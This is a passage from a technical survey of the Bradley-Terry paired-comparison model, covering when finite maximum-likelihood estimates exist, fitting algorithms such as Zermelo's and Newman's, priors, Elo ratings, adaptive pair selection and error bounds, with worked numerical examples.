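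A more serious problem arises if sharpness varies between pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay more attention to some pairs than to others and may have a default answer. The paper's model gives the log-odds for a pair as

β_ij(v_i − v_j) + η_ij,

where v is the reward, β_ij is the attention paid to the pair and η_ij is the pull of the default. For any rewards at all, some set of defaults fits the data exactly, so even the order of the rewards is unknown. With no defaults, varying attention can still explain any rewards that put each compared pair in the right order. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, nor would a larger reward model. This is partly because the model is so flexible, with at least one free number for every pair. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by assuming that attention is the same for every pair and that there are no defaults,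 but comparison data can't confirm that its scores measure reward alone.

### When the data have no finite estimate

A real data set contains win counts rather than exact probabilities. In 1957 Lester Ford proved that such data have a unique maximum likelihood estimate with finite scores if and only if, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, the resulting network must be strongly connected, meaning that we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

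The condition is necessary. Suppose no item in group B has ever beaten an item in group A. Multiplying every weight in A by a number greater than 1 leaves the probabilities within each group unchanged and makes each win by A over B more probable. If A has any wins over B, the likelihood keeps rising as the multiplier grows, so no finite weights maximize it. If A has none, the graph is disconnected and the estimate isn't unique.

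Ford's condition is also sufficient for a unique best fit with finite scores. If scores that add up to zero spread very far apart, some two neighbors in the ordered list must have a large gap between them. By Ford's condition, some item below this gap has beaten some item above it. The model gives that upset a probability near 0, which makes the likelihood nearly 0, so the best fit must have finite scores. It is unique because the log-likelihood bends downward along any straight line that changes the score differences.

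For a simple failure, suppose people compare each pair of three items four times. A beats B and C every time, and B beats C three times out of four. Give B a weight of 3, C a weight of 1 and A a weight of a. The likelihood is

(a / (a + 3))⁴ × (a / (a + 1))⁴ × (3/4)³ × (1/4).

| Weight of A | Score of A minus score of C | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.0021 |
| 30 | 3.40 | 0.0632 |
| 300 | 5.70 | 0.1000 |
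| 3,000 | 8.01 | 0.1049 |
| no limit | infinite | approaches 0.1055 |

Each increase in A's weight improves the fit, but by less and less. The data are strong evidence that A is better than B, because the results are about 50 times less probable under equal weights than under very unequal ones. They are little evidence about whether A's weight is 300 or 3,000. An item with an 80% chance of beating each of the others would still win all eight of its comparisons about 17% of the time.

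Changing the link function wouldn't help if the new function also approaches 1 without reaching it. Yan points out that Thurstone's model has the same problem. Choosing scores that make each item's expected wins equal its actual wins wouldn't help either, because an undefeated item's expected wins are always below its actual wins when the scores are finite. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) shows that such estimates also require strong connection.

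The condition often fails in sports. Yan mentions the 2007 and 2008 seasons of the National Football League, in which 32 teams each faced only 13 opponents and at least one team won or lost every game. With many comparisons of each pair, failure becomes unlikely. Suppose that the graph is connected, that each compared pair meets at least L times and that no true weight is more than κ times another. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) proves that a finite estimate then exists with probability at least

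1 − n(n − 1)(κ / (1 + κ))^L.

For ten items, a 95% guarantee from this formula requires 72 comparisons per pair if κ = 9 and 746 if κ = 99. Far fewer are usually enough, because the proof requires both items in every compared pair to win at least once, whereas Ford's condition allows many pairs in which one item wins every comparison.

Treating ties as a third outcome complicates the condition, because the model then has another parameter to estimate, which sets how readily ties occur. In *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models*, Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues (2025) found a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique finite estimate in a broad family of such models. Earlier conditions were sufficient but too strict, so some data sets that have such an estimate did not meet them.

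### Finding probabilities of 0 and 1

Fitting programs usually improve the weights in small steps, so they may not reveal that an estimate is infinite. With the three items above, a program that stops when the likelihood barely changes would give A a large but arbitrary score. Butler and Whelan (2000) say in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that programs usually reach their step limit because some estimates don't exist. They recommend checking the pattern of wins before fitting.

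Their method uses the same arrows from winners to losers. For any two items i and j:

- If arrows lead from i to j and back, the estimated probability is strictly between 0 and 1.
- If arrows lead from i to j but not back, the estimated probability that i beats j is 1.
- If arrows lead in neither direction, the data allow any probability.

Probabilities can be arbitrary even when the comparison graph is connected. If A and C have both beaten B, and there are no other results, the data do not determine whether A is better than C.

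Checking for undefeated or winless items doesn't find every case where an estimated probability is 0 or 1. In one of Butler and Whelan's examples, teams a and b beat each other once, c and d beat each other once, and a also beats c once. Every team has a win and a loss, but neither c nor d has beaten a or b. The estimated probability that b beats d is therefore 1, although they never met and the only game between the two pairs is a's win over c.

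After finding the extreme probabilities, the analyst removes the games whose results have probability 1 under the model and fits finite weights within each remaining group. Here a and b have equal weights, as do c and d. Butler and Whelan rank teams across groups by the win rate each team would expect if it played every other team equally often, counting any arbitrary probability as 1/2. The expected win rate is 0.833 for a and b, and 0.167 for c and d.

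Making the model more flexible can make the problem worse. Suppose the home team won every game between a and b and between c and d, and a beat c at c's home. If the model also estimates a home advantage, it can give all five results probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. It can fit the results this well only because five games are too few to test the model.

### Estimates on the boundary

Restricting the scores to a closed, bounded range guarantees that a maximum-likelihood estimate exists, because the likelihood is continuous. This estimate is unique if the comparison graph is connected and the scores must sum to zero, but the chosen limit may largely determine the result. Penalties and priors can also keep estimates finite.

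Take the three items again, with A undefeated and B beating C three times out of four, and limit the largest weight to κ times the smallest. The fit pushes A and C as far apart as it can, so their weights are κ and 1. B's weight w then maximizes the likelihood when

5w² + (κ + 1)w − 3κ = 0.

For κ = 9, w is 1.53. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| κ | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C |
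|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.855 | 0.900 | 0.605 |
| 99 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.724 |
| 999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.747 |
| no limit | approaches 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 0.750 |

In every row with a limit, the estimated probability that A beats C is the highest the limit allows. With κ = 20, the same comparison results would give an estimate of 0.952. The limit also lowers the estimated probability that B beats C, from 0.75 to 0.605 with κ = 9, although the results between B and C are well within the limit on their own. As in the earlier chain of three items, the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C must together fit within the allowed range.

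A limit can bias estimates even if the true weights satisfy it. Suppose two items have weights of 9 and 1, and an analyst correctly sets κ = 9. The better item's true probability of winning is 0.9, so it wins ten out of ten comparisons 35% of the time. The limit then lowers the estimated probability from 1 to 0.9, but it doesn't raise the estimate when the item wins fewer than nine, so the average estimate is 0.865.

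Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, found the same pattern with more items. They simulated 25 items with scores evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and five comparisons of each pair. When they limited the estimates to the same range, the estimated scores were too low on average for the best items and too high for the worst. They consider this unfair to the best competitors.

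Their remedy is to limit the estimates to a range slightly wider than that of the true scores. In the simulation, a range from −2 to 2 greatly reduced the largest bias. They also proved that for n items and k comparisons of each pair, the worst bias shrinks no faster than 1/√(nk) when the estimates are limited to the exact range of the true scores. With any fixed wider range, it shrinks at least as fast as (ln n + ln k) / (nk), and the mean squared error still falls at the best possible rate. Widening the range works because, with enough data, the unrestricted estimate is usually finite and inside the wider range, so the limit has no effect.

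The analyst still has to know a range that contains the true scores. With small data sets, stretching the range also doesn't remove the problem of undefeated items, because the estimate moves to the edge of the wider range.

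## Fitting the weights to comparison data

When the data have a finite maximum likelihood estimate, no general formula gives it directly, so programs start from a guess, such as equal weights, and improve it in steps. The methods differ in how many steps they need, how much work each step takes, and how they handle items with few comparisons or no losses.

### The likelihood and its peak

Let c_ij be the number of times item i beat item j, and let m_ij = c_ij + c_ji be the number of comparisons between them. The logarithm of the likelihood has one term for each comparison:

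ℓ = Σ c_ij ln σ(s_i − s_j),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of items.

The log-likelihood ℓ is concave in the scores, meaning it never bends upward. The first derivative of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), and the second is −σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is always negative. Each term is therefore a concave function of a difference in scores, and a sum of concave functions is concave. So a program that increases ℓ step by step can't get stuck at a lower local maximum, because any point where the slope is zero in every direction is a global maximum.

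The same function is not concave in the weights. Suppose an item wins one of its four comparisons with an item of weight 1. Its log-likelihood is ln w − 4 ln(w + 1), which peaks at w = 1/3 but is convex when w is above 1. A method that uses the curvature, such as Newton's method, can step in the wrong direction in that region.

At the peak, a tiny change in s_i must leave ℓ unchanged. Each win of i over j adds 1 − p_ij to the slope, and each loss subtracts p_ij, so

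Σ_j [c_ij(1 − p_ij) − c_ji p_ij] = Σ_j c_ij − Σ_j m_ij p_ij = 0.

The first sum after the equals sign is the item's actual number of wins, and the second is its expected number. The best-fitting weights are therefore the ones that make these two numbers equal for every item. This condition was an assumption in the maximum entropy derivation, but here it follows from maximizing the likelihood.

The condition also means that the fit depends only on how often each pair was compared and on each item's total wins. This is why A, B and C all received the same weight in the evenly balanced loop.

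### Zermelo's algorithm

Write T_i for the total wins of item i. Since p_ij = w_i / (w_i + w_j), the condition becomes

w_i = T_i / Σ_j [m_ij / (w_i + w_j)].

The weights appear on both sides of the equation, so it doesn't give them directly. Zermelo's method puts the current weights into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new weight, and repeats. Each step multiplies an item's weight by its actual wins divided by its expected wins under the current weights, so an item that has won more often than expected gets a larger weight.

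Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives a neat explanation of why this never lowers the likelihood. The log-likelihood is hard to maximize because of its terms −ln(w_i + w_j), which tie the weights together. The curve −ln x lies above all its tangent lines, so replacing each of these terms with its tangent at the current weights produces a simpler function Q that is never above ℓ and touches it at the current weights. In Q, each weight has its own separate part,

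T_i ln w_i − w_i Σ_j [m_ij / (old w_i + old w_j)],

plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives exactly Zermelo's new weight. Therefore

ℓ(new) ≥ Q(new) ≥ Q(old) = ℓ(old).

The general method is called minorization–maximization, or MM. Hunter used it to fit versions of the model that allow for ties, a home advantage or rankings of several items.

The method is still in use. *RankJudge* (2026), which builds tests for language models that act as judges, fits its weights this way and converts them to Elo ratings with 1500 added. An item with no wins gets a weight of zero after one step. Zero has no logarithm, so the program raises any weight below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value. This minimum, rather than the data, would therefore set a winless item's rating at −2500.

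### Newman's faster version

Zermelo's algorithm can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, found a faster one by arranging the same condition differently. Since 1 − p_ij = w_j / (w_i + w_j), the condition can also be written as

Σ_j [c_ij w_j / (w_i + w_j)] = w_i Σ_j [c_ji / (w_i + w_j)],

which suggests the update

w_i ← Σ_j [c_ij w_j / (w_i + w_j)] / Σ_j [c_ji / (w_i + w_j)].

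Newman proved that updating one item at a time in this way also raises the likelihood until it reaches the maximum, if there is one. The denominator is zero for an undefeated item, so its weight becomes infinite at once, whereas under Zermelo's rule it would grow forever.

A small example shows both rules at work. Four teams play 22 games, with these results:

| Team | over A | over B | over C | over D | Total wins |
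|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | – | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 3 | – | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 3 | – | 7 |

A never met C, and B never met D. Start with every weight at 1. Newman's rule gives A a weight of

(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) / (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.5 / 3.5 = 0.43.

The calculation for B uses this new value and gives (3 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.5) = 3.4 / 2.9 = 1.17. The same method gives 0.56 for C and 1.69 for D. Dividing all four by their geometric mean, 0.83, completes the first pass.

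| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 pass | 0.516 | 1.413 | 0.672 | 2.041 |
| After 2 passes | 0.677 | 1.034 | 0.624 | 2.287 |
| After 12 passes | 0.640 | 1.043 | 0.660 | 2.270 |

To check the final weights, compute A's expected wins. A played B five times and D five times, so the model expects

5 × 0.640 / (0.640 + 1.043) + 5 × 0.640 / (0.640 + 2.270) = 1.90 + 1.10 = 3.00,

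which is the number of games A won. D comes out ahead of B despite having fewer wins, because D won 7 of 9 games and B won 8 of 13. If the two met, D should win about 69% of the time.

D's final weight is 3.5 times A's. After two passes of updating one team at a time, Newman's rule gives a ratio of 3.4, while Zermelo's gives only 2.7.

The difference is much larger in bigger problems. Newman simulated 1,000 players and 50,000 games and counted the passes needed to calculate every player's chance of beating an average player to within one in a million. Zermelo's algorithm took 1,270 passes on average and Newman's took 12. On five real data sets the gain was smaller, ranging from 3.4 times for American football to 41 times for photographs that people had compared by apparent age. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the idea to rankings of more than two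 items and reports gains of roughly 5 to 400 times.

Newman's rule needs the weights to be updated one at a time. Suppose A beat B three times and lost once, so the correct ratio of their weights is 3. Starting from 1 and 1, updating both together gives 3 and 1/3, then 1 and 1 again, and the cycle repeats forever. Updating A first gives A a weight of 3, and B's update then leaves B at 1, so the ratio is correct after one pass. The four teams have a similar problem because A and C played only B and D. If all four weights are updated together, the ratio of D's weight to A's goes from 1 to 8.2, then to 1.6, then to 7.7. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* proves that simultaneous updates can fail to converge, and attributes the speed of Newman's method more to updating the weights one at a time than to the new formula.

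Newton's method needs fewer steps than either algorithm but does far more work in each, because it has to solve a system of equations, and that work grows with the cube of the number of items. Newman considers it typically the fastest for small problems. Hunter found the opposite in a test with 83 items, using results from the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American motor racing series. The MM algorithm took 26 steps and 0.22 million arithmetic operations. Newton's method took 10 steps and 14.45 million operations, and Hunter had to replace four of its steps with MM steps because they would have lowered the likelihood. However, Hunter was fitting a Plackett-Luce model to whole races, and found the small number of MM steps surprising.

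### The same fit as logistic regression

The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, so standard statistical software can fit it without a special algorithm. Logistic regression is the usual method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several variables. It multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds up the results and applies σ to the total.

Logistic regression can fit the Bradley-Terry model to data with one row for each comparison and one column for each item. In each row, the first item in the comparison gets 1, the second gets −1 and all others get 0. With four items A, B, C and D, a game between A and D becomes the row (1, 0, 0, −1), and its outcome is 1 if A won and 0 if D won. The coefficients are the scores, so the regression's predicted probability that A wins is σ(s_A − s_D). This is the same as the Bradley-Terry probability, so the two models have the same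 likelihood and therefore the same estimates. Dropping one item's column sets its score to zero, which fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every score.

The regression should normally omit the intercept, a constant that the software adds to every row, because it would favor whichever item came first. An intercept is useful when the order matters. Hunter notes that when the home team always comes first, the intercept is the home advantage. It could likewise measure a preference for the first of two chatbot answers.

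### Rank Centrality

Negahban, Oh and Shah's method, Rank Centrality, estimates the weights without maximizing the likelihood. It imagines a walker who moves from item to item and tends to move toward winners:

1. Find the largest number of opponents that any item has, and call it d.
2. From item i, pick each of its opponents with probability 1/d. If i has fewer than d opponents, the walker may pick none and stay put.
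3. If the walker picks opponent j, move there with probability equal to the share of their comparisons that j won. Otherwise stay at i.
4. Repeat until the share of time spent at each item settles down. These shares are the estimated weights.

To see why this works, suppose the observed win rates equal the true probabilities. If the walker is at each item with probability proportional to its weight, the rate of moves from i to j is proportional to

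w_i × (1/d) × w_j / (w_i + w_j).

Swapping i and j leaves this expression unchanged, so moves from i to j are as frequent as moves from j to i, and the visiting rates stay constant. If the comparison graph is connected, no other visiting rates stay constant.

In the four-team example, every team had two opponents, so d = 2. From A, the walker moves to B with probability 1/2 × 3/5 = 0.3 and to D with probability 1/2 × 4/5 = 0.4, and stays at A with probability 0.3. The long-run shares are close to the maximum likelihood weights, rescaled here to add up to 1.

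| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | 0.134 | 0.225 | 0.151 | 0.490 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.139 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.492 |

They differ because Rank Centrality uses only the win rate for each pair, so the four games between C and D count as much as the eight between B and C. As a result, its weights predict 4.14 wins for C, who won 4.

The two approaches are closely related because Newman's form of the condition is also the balance condition for a walker who moves from i to j at the rate c_ji / (w_i + w_j). Fang and colleagues describe a method that finds the walker's visiting rates, uses them as the new weights to update the rates of movement, and repeats. The method converges to the maximum likelihood estimate.

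Neither approach is clearly faster. Each step of either takes roughly one calculation per compared pair, and the total depends on the number of steps. Rank Centrality is slow when the walker often stays where it is or when few comparisons link one part of the network to another. In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that its errors were about the same as those of maximum likelihood. Both did better than ranking items by their overall win rate, which remains wrong even with unlimited data if some items face harder opponents.

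An undefeated item is a problem here too, because the walker can never leave it. One remedy is to add a small number of wins, such as one, for each item in every compared pair.

### Penalties and priors

Items with few comparisons can get extreme estimates, even when those estimates are finite. In Hunter's NASCAR data, P. J. Jones had the highest score after entering one race and finishing fourth. Rank Centrality also ranked Jones first.

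A hard limit on the weights would prevent the most extreme estimates, but it treats every score within the limit as equally plausible. A ridge penalty makes large scores gradually less attractive. It chooses the scores that maximize

ℓ − (ρ/2) Σ s_i²,

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. This gives the same result as a Bayesian approach that starts from a normal prior, a belief before seeing the data that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/ρ. The estimate is then the most probable set of scores given both the prior and the data.

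Newman prefers a logistic prior, under which an item's probability of beating an average opponent is, before any comparisons, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving every item two imaginary games against an opponent of weight 1, one won and one lost. Every item then has at least one win and one loss, and the imaginary opponent links all the items, so a finite estimate always exists.

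Suppose A and B are the only two items and A wins every comparison. The table gives the estimated probability that A beats B, with ρ = 1 for the ridge penalty.

| A's wins | Maximum likelihood | Hard bound, κ = 9 | Ridge penalty | Logistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.663 | 0.742 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.940 |
| 100 of 100 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.992 |

The hard bound gives the same probability estimate after one win as after a hundred, while the other two methods start with a cautious estimate that moves toward 1 as evidence accumulates.

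Under maximum likelihood, each item's actual wins equal its expected wins. With a ridge penalty, actual wins minus expected wins is ρs_i, which keeps growing with the score. With the logistic prior, the difference is 2σ(s_i) − 1, which is always less than one win. A has ten actual wins, and its expected wins are 8.94 with the ridge penalty and 9.40 with the logistic prior. The logistic prior therefore shrinks the scores less for items that really are far better than the rest.

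Other priors are possible, but some have odd effects. Fang and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis in which John Whelan set four criteria for a prior: it should treat all items alike, treat wins and losses symmetrically, be a proper probability distribution and not change when an item is removed from the list. The normal prior meets all four, as does a family of priors equivalent to adding imaginary results. A Dirichlet prior on the weights, another common choice, fails at least one.

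A prior also produces estimates where the data can't determine them. If two pools of chess players have never played each other, a ridge penalty or a logistic prior will still put everyone on one scale, because it pulls both pools toward the same center. Predictions for games between the pools then depend on the assumption that the pools are about equally strong.

### Elo updates

An Elo rating changes after every game, without refitting the earlier ones. If player i meets player j, the new rating is

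R_i + K(y − p_ij),

where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p_ij is the predicted probability of a win, and K sets the size of the change. Player j's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K = 32, a player who is 200 points ahead has a predicted probability of 0.76, and so gains 7.7 points for a win or loses 24.3 for a loss.

The expression y − p_ij is also the slope of that game's log-likelihood with respect to s_i, so Elo's rule is stochastic gradient ascent, taking one step uphill using only the latest game. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) uses the same likelihood to derive both this rule and an update based on all the games at once. The equivalence is specific to the logistic curve. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) points out that Elo's original rule, which used the normal curve, was not a gradient step for Thurstone's model, because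 that step would need an extra factor that depends on the rating gap.

Since the steps never shrink, Elo ratings keep fluctuating even if the players' abilities don't change. The ratings also depend on the order of the games. Suppose two players start at 1500 and win one game each, with K = 32. The winner of the first game rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. The first winner then loses 17.5 points in the second game, because the result was a slight upset, and the ratings end at 1498.5 and 1501.5. Fitting both games together would rate the players equally.

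For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* prefers a full fit when the whole history is available. It suggests that analysts who use Elo draw 1,000 random samples from the record of games, with repeats allowed, and recompute the ratings for each sample to see how much they vary.

*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that Elo learns fixed Bradley-Terry weights at a rate competitive with the best methods. Elo is also simple enough for players to check their own ratings. Its main advantage is that it can track players whose abilities change, because old games lose influence as new ones arrive. A plain full fit gives a game from ten years ago as much influence as one from yesterday. Elo therefore suits chess federations, which need current ratings, while a full fit suits items that stay the same, such as recipes in a taste test or fixed versions of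 an AI system.

### Choosing the next pair

Twenty items form 190 pairs, so comparing every pair is often impractical. An analyst choosing the pairs in advance should avoid leaving groups of items with few comparisons between them. Negahban and colleagues recommend a large spectral gap, which means that the position of a random walk between compared items soon depends very little on where it started.

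The analyst can also choose each pair after seeing the earlier results. The likelihood keeps the same form because the true scores affect the choice only through those results. A natural choice is a pair whose result is hard to predict. For detecting small changes in the score gap, one comparison of two equal items is about as informative as 25 comparisons of a pair in which one item has a 99% chance of winning, because the variances of the outcomes are 0.25 and 0.0099.

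Comparing two pieces whose result is hard to predict may not improve the ranking much. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) considers teachers who compare pieces of student work. Suppose A and B are clearly the best two pieces, but it is unclear which is better. C and E have not been compared, though E has lost to every piece except C. A rule that looks at each pair separately may treat C against E as just as uncertain as A against B, and waste a comparison on it. A Bradley-Terry model would partly avoid this mistake, because its scores already take E's other losses into account.

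Their alternative is a knowledge gradient. For each possible pair, the program works out how either result would change its estimates, averages the improvement across the two results, and picks the pair with the largest average. An exact calculation for 20 items would take 380 lengthy simulations before every comparison, so they use a quick approximation. They tested three measures of improvement: the expected change in the ranking, the reduction in uncertainty about each item's rank, and how clearly the scores separate.

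In simulations with low or moderate noise, the simpler rule of picking the pair with the least predictable result recovered the ranking best. The knowledge gradient based on separating the scores did better only at the highest noise level. Jayasinghe and colleagues also found that a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model generally recovered rankings more accurately than an earlier method that estimates preferences for each pair directly.

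If a program that chooses pairs adaptively stops comparing some of them too early, it may never correct a mistaken estimate about them. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true scores if every pair keeps receiving at least a fixed share of the comparisons, which a program can ensure by occasionally picking a pair at random. They also cite a warning that choosing pairs adaptively can inflate the standard measure of a ranking's reliability.

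## How many comparisons are needed, and how the answer depends on the bound

When one item almost always beats another, each comparison between them gives little information about the size of their score gap, so the number needed to estimate the gap from that pair alone grows exponentially with the gap. Comparing each item with others that have similar scores avoids most of the extra comparisons that large gaps require, both in large tournaments and in training AI models on human feedback.

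### One pair of items

Suppose people compare two items m times, and the better one wins each comparison with probability p. Each comparison carries information p(1 − p) about the score gap. This number measures how sharply the log-likelihood bends at its peak, and a sharper peak leaves less room for error. With enough comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

1 / √(m p(1 − p)).

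A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 100 / (p(1 − p)) comparisons. For a gap of d, this equals

100 (e^d + 2 + e^(−d)).

| Score gap | Upsets | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 400 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 510 |
| 2 | 1 in 8.4 | 950 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 2.2 million |

When the gap is large, the squared standard error is about 1 divided by the number of upsets. A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about 100 upsets, and at a gap of 10 an upset occurs only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

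Other questions about the same pair can take far fewer comparisons to answer. At a gap of 10, 400 comparisons would probably contain no upset and so give no finite estimate of the gap, but they would leave little doubt about which item is better or that it nearly always wins. In a near-tie, the gap is easier to estimate, but it is harder to tell which item is better. If the gap is 0.1, the better item wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons before the estimated gap is typically two standard errors from zero.

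### Reaching a large gap in small steps

If nine other items divide the gap of 10 between the two into ten steps of 1, the analyst can estimate each step from comparisons between neighbors and add up the results. The errors are independent, so their variances add. For a total variance of 0.01, each step needs a variance of 0.001, which takes about 5,090 comparisons. The ten steps take about 51,000 comparisons in total, whereas comparing the two end items directly takes 2.2 million.

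Smaller steps aren't always better, because every extra step adds its own error. With k equal steps, the total for a gap of d is

100 k² (e^(d/k) + 2 + e^(−d/k)).

For a gap of 10, four steps of 2.5 take about 23,000 comparisons, while twenty steps of 0.5 take about 170,000. The total is smallest with steps of about 2.4, where the better item wins 92% of the time. With steps of that size, the total grows with the square of the gap instead of exponentially.

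Careless answers also distort the estimated gap less when it is measured in small steps. Suppose the true gap is 10, people answer at random 10% of the time, and the analyst doesn't allow for this. The better item then wins 95% of direct comparisons, and the plain Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of only 2.9. If the gap is instead divided into ten equal steps, the better item in each neighboring pair wins 70.8% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the ten estimated steps add up to 8.9.

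### Comparisons as an electrical network

Most datasets connect two items through many chains of comparisons. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* combines these chains by treating the comparison graph as an electrical network. Each compared pair is a wire, and its conductance, the inverse of its resistance, is the pair's total information, m p(1 − p). Resistances add along a chain, as variances do, and conductances add across parallel chains. The effective resistance between two items is the resistance of the single wire that could replace the network between them. In large samples, it approximates the variance of the estimated gap between their scores.

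In Dykstra's taste test, for example, nobody compared versions 3 and 4. Their estimated score gap is 0.47, and with Bradley's weights the effective resistance between them is 0.082. The standard error is the square root of this, or 0.29. The 372 comparisons therefore estimate this gap about as precisely as 51 direct comparisons would. A 95% interval for the probability that version 3 beats version 4 runs from about 0.48 to 0.74, so the data don't show which is better.

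### Errors across a whole list

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and colleagues study the minimax error of estimating all n scores from N comparisons. This is the smallest average sum of squared errors that a method can guarantee, whatever the true scores are.

The answer depends on a matrix called the Laplacian of the comparison graph. Let f_ij be the share of the N comparisons that are between items i and j. The Laplacian has −f_ij in row i and column j, and its diagonal entries are the shares of comparisons that involve each item. Multiplying it on both sides by a list of errors v gives

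Σ f_ij (v_i − v_j)²,

where the sum covers every pair once. This sum measures how much the errors affect the pairs that people compared.

Let g be the smallest value of the sum when the errors add up to zero and their squares add up to 1. This is the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, and it measures how well connected the graph is. If few comparisons link one half of the items to the other, raising every score in one half and lowering every score in the other by the same amount changes the gap for few compared pairs, so g is small and the data provide little information about such an error. If the graph is disconnected, g is zero.

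Shah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed bound on the scores and enough comparisons, the minimax error is at least a constant times n²/N, and the error of the maximum likelihood estimate is at most another constant times n/(gN). If people compare every pair equally often, g is 2/(n − 1), so both limits are proportional to n²/N and no method can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The average squared error per item is then proportional to n/N. Doubling the number of items therefore requires about twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy per item, even though the number of pairs roughly quadruples.

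The table shows the effect of choosing different pairs to compare. The last column applies the large-sample formula to 100 equally good items, with comparisons spread evenly over the chosen pairs and a typical error of 0.1 per score.

| Graph | Pairs compared | Minimax error | Comparisons for 100 equal items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | every pair | n²/N | 20,000 |
| Star | one central item with each of the others | n²/N | 39,000 |
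| Barbell | every pair within each half, and one pair across | n³/N to n⁴/N | 270,000 |
| Cycle | neighbors around a circle | n³/N to n⁴/N | 330,000 |
| Path | neighbors along a line | n³/N to n⁴/N | 660,000 |

The path does badly here because all the items are equal, so errors accumulate along its long chain without any comparison becoming more informative. In the earlier example, the chain saved comparisons because the items at its ends were far apart in strength.

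The number of comparisons needed in a star also depends on the scores. If the central item's score is 5 above every other item's, each comparison gives about 1/38 as much information as one between items with equal scores, and the total rises from 39,000 to about 1.5 million. This difference is hidden when a result puts its dependence on the score bound into a constant.

When the number of comparisons is limited, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a graph in which each item has only a few opponents but every large group is well linked to the rest. It achieves the same n²/N rate as the complete graph, which needs at least one comparison for every pair, or nearly 500,000 for 1,000 items.

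They tested these predictions on Amazon Mechanical Turk with three tasks: judging the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. For each task they randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five graphs, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers of five workers at a time. The complete graph generally gave the smallest errors and the path the largest. These results are useful support for the advice about which pairs to compare, because real answers may not follow the model.

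Letting people choose the best of three or four items instead of two changes only the constants, as does having them rate single items. The choice between ratings and comparisons therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues estimated scores from five workers who rated items and five who compared them. Using comparisons instead of ratings lowered the average squared error from 0.330 to 0.168 for distances between cities and from 0.508 to 0.444 for the pitch of sounds. The two methods were about equal for counting spelling mistakes.

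### How the guarantee depends on the bound

The constant in the upper limit on the error grows like κ⁴. Let γ be the smallest possible variance of a comparison, κ / (1 + κ)². The upper limit from Shah and colleagues includes the factor ζ²/γ², where ζ is 1/(4γ) for the Bradley-Terry model, so the constant is 1/(16γ⁴). Their 2015 preprint has ζ/γ in its limit on the average error, but its proof gives ζ²/γ², as does the version published in 2016.

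Even the corrected constant is larger than necessary for the Bradley-Terry model, because the proof uses ζ as an upper limit on a quantity that never exceeds 1 in this model. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, set ζ to 1 when they restate the result, which leaves 1/γ².

The table shows how many times more comparisons each calculation requires than it would for equal items. The second column uses the large-sample variance, which is at most 1/(4γ) times its value for equal items on the same graph.

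| κ | Large-sample variance, at most | Guarantee with ζ = 1 | Guarantee as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 60 |
| 99 | 25 | 640 | 410,000 |
| 999 | 250 | 63,000 | 3.9 billion |

The last two columns give the number of comparisons the proofs require, but an analyst may need far fewer. The published guarantee has the best possible dependence on n and N when the bound is fixed, though Bong and Rinaldo point out that its dependence on the bound can be improved.

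This kind of result needs some bound, which is why Shah and colleagues call it "fundamental". Suppose the higher-scored item wins all N comparisons. This happens with probability at least 1/2^N, because the better item wins each comparison at least half the time. The results would be equally compatible with scores a million times larger, so no method could determine which scores were right. Without a bound, the true scores could be arbitrarily far from any estimate. The squared error would then have no upper limit, even when multiplied by 1/2^N, so the worst-case average error is infinite.

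### Sparse random comparisons

The average error can be small even when a few scores have large errors. Statisticians therefore also study uniform consistency, meaning the largest error among the scores approaches zero as the list grows.

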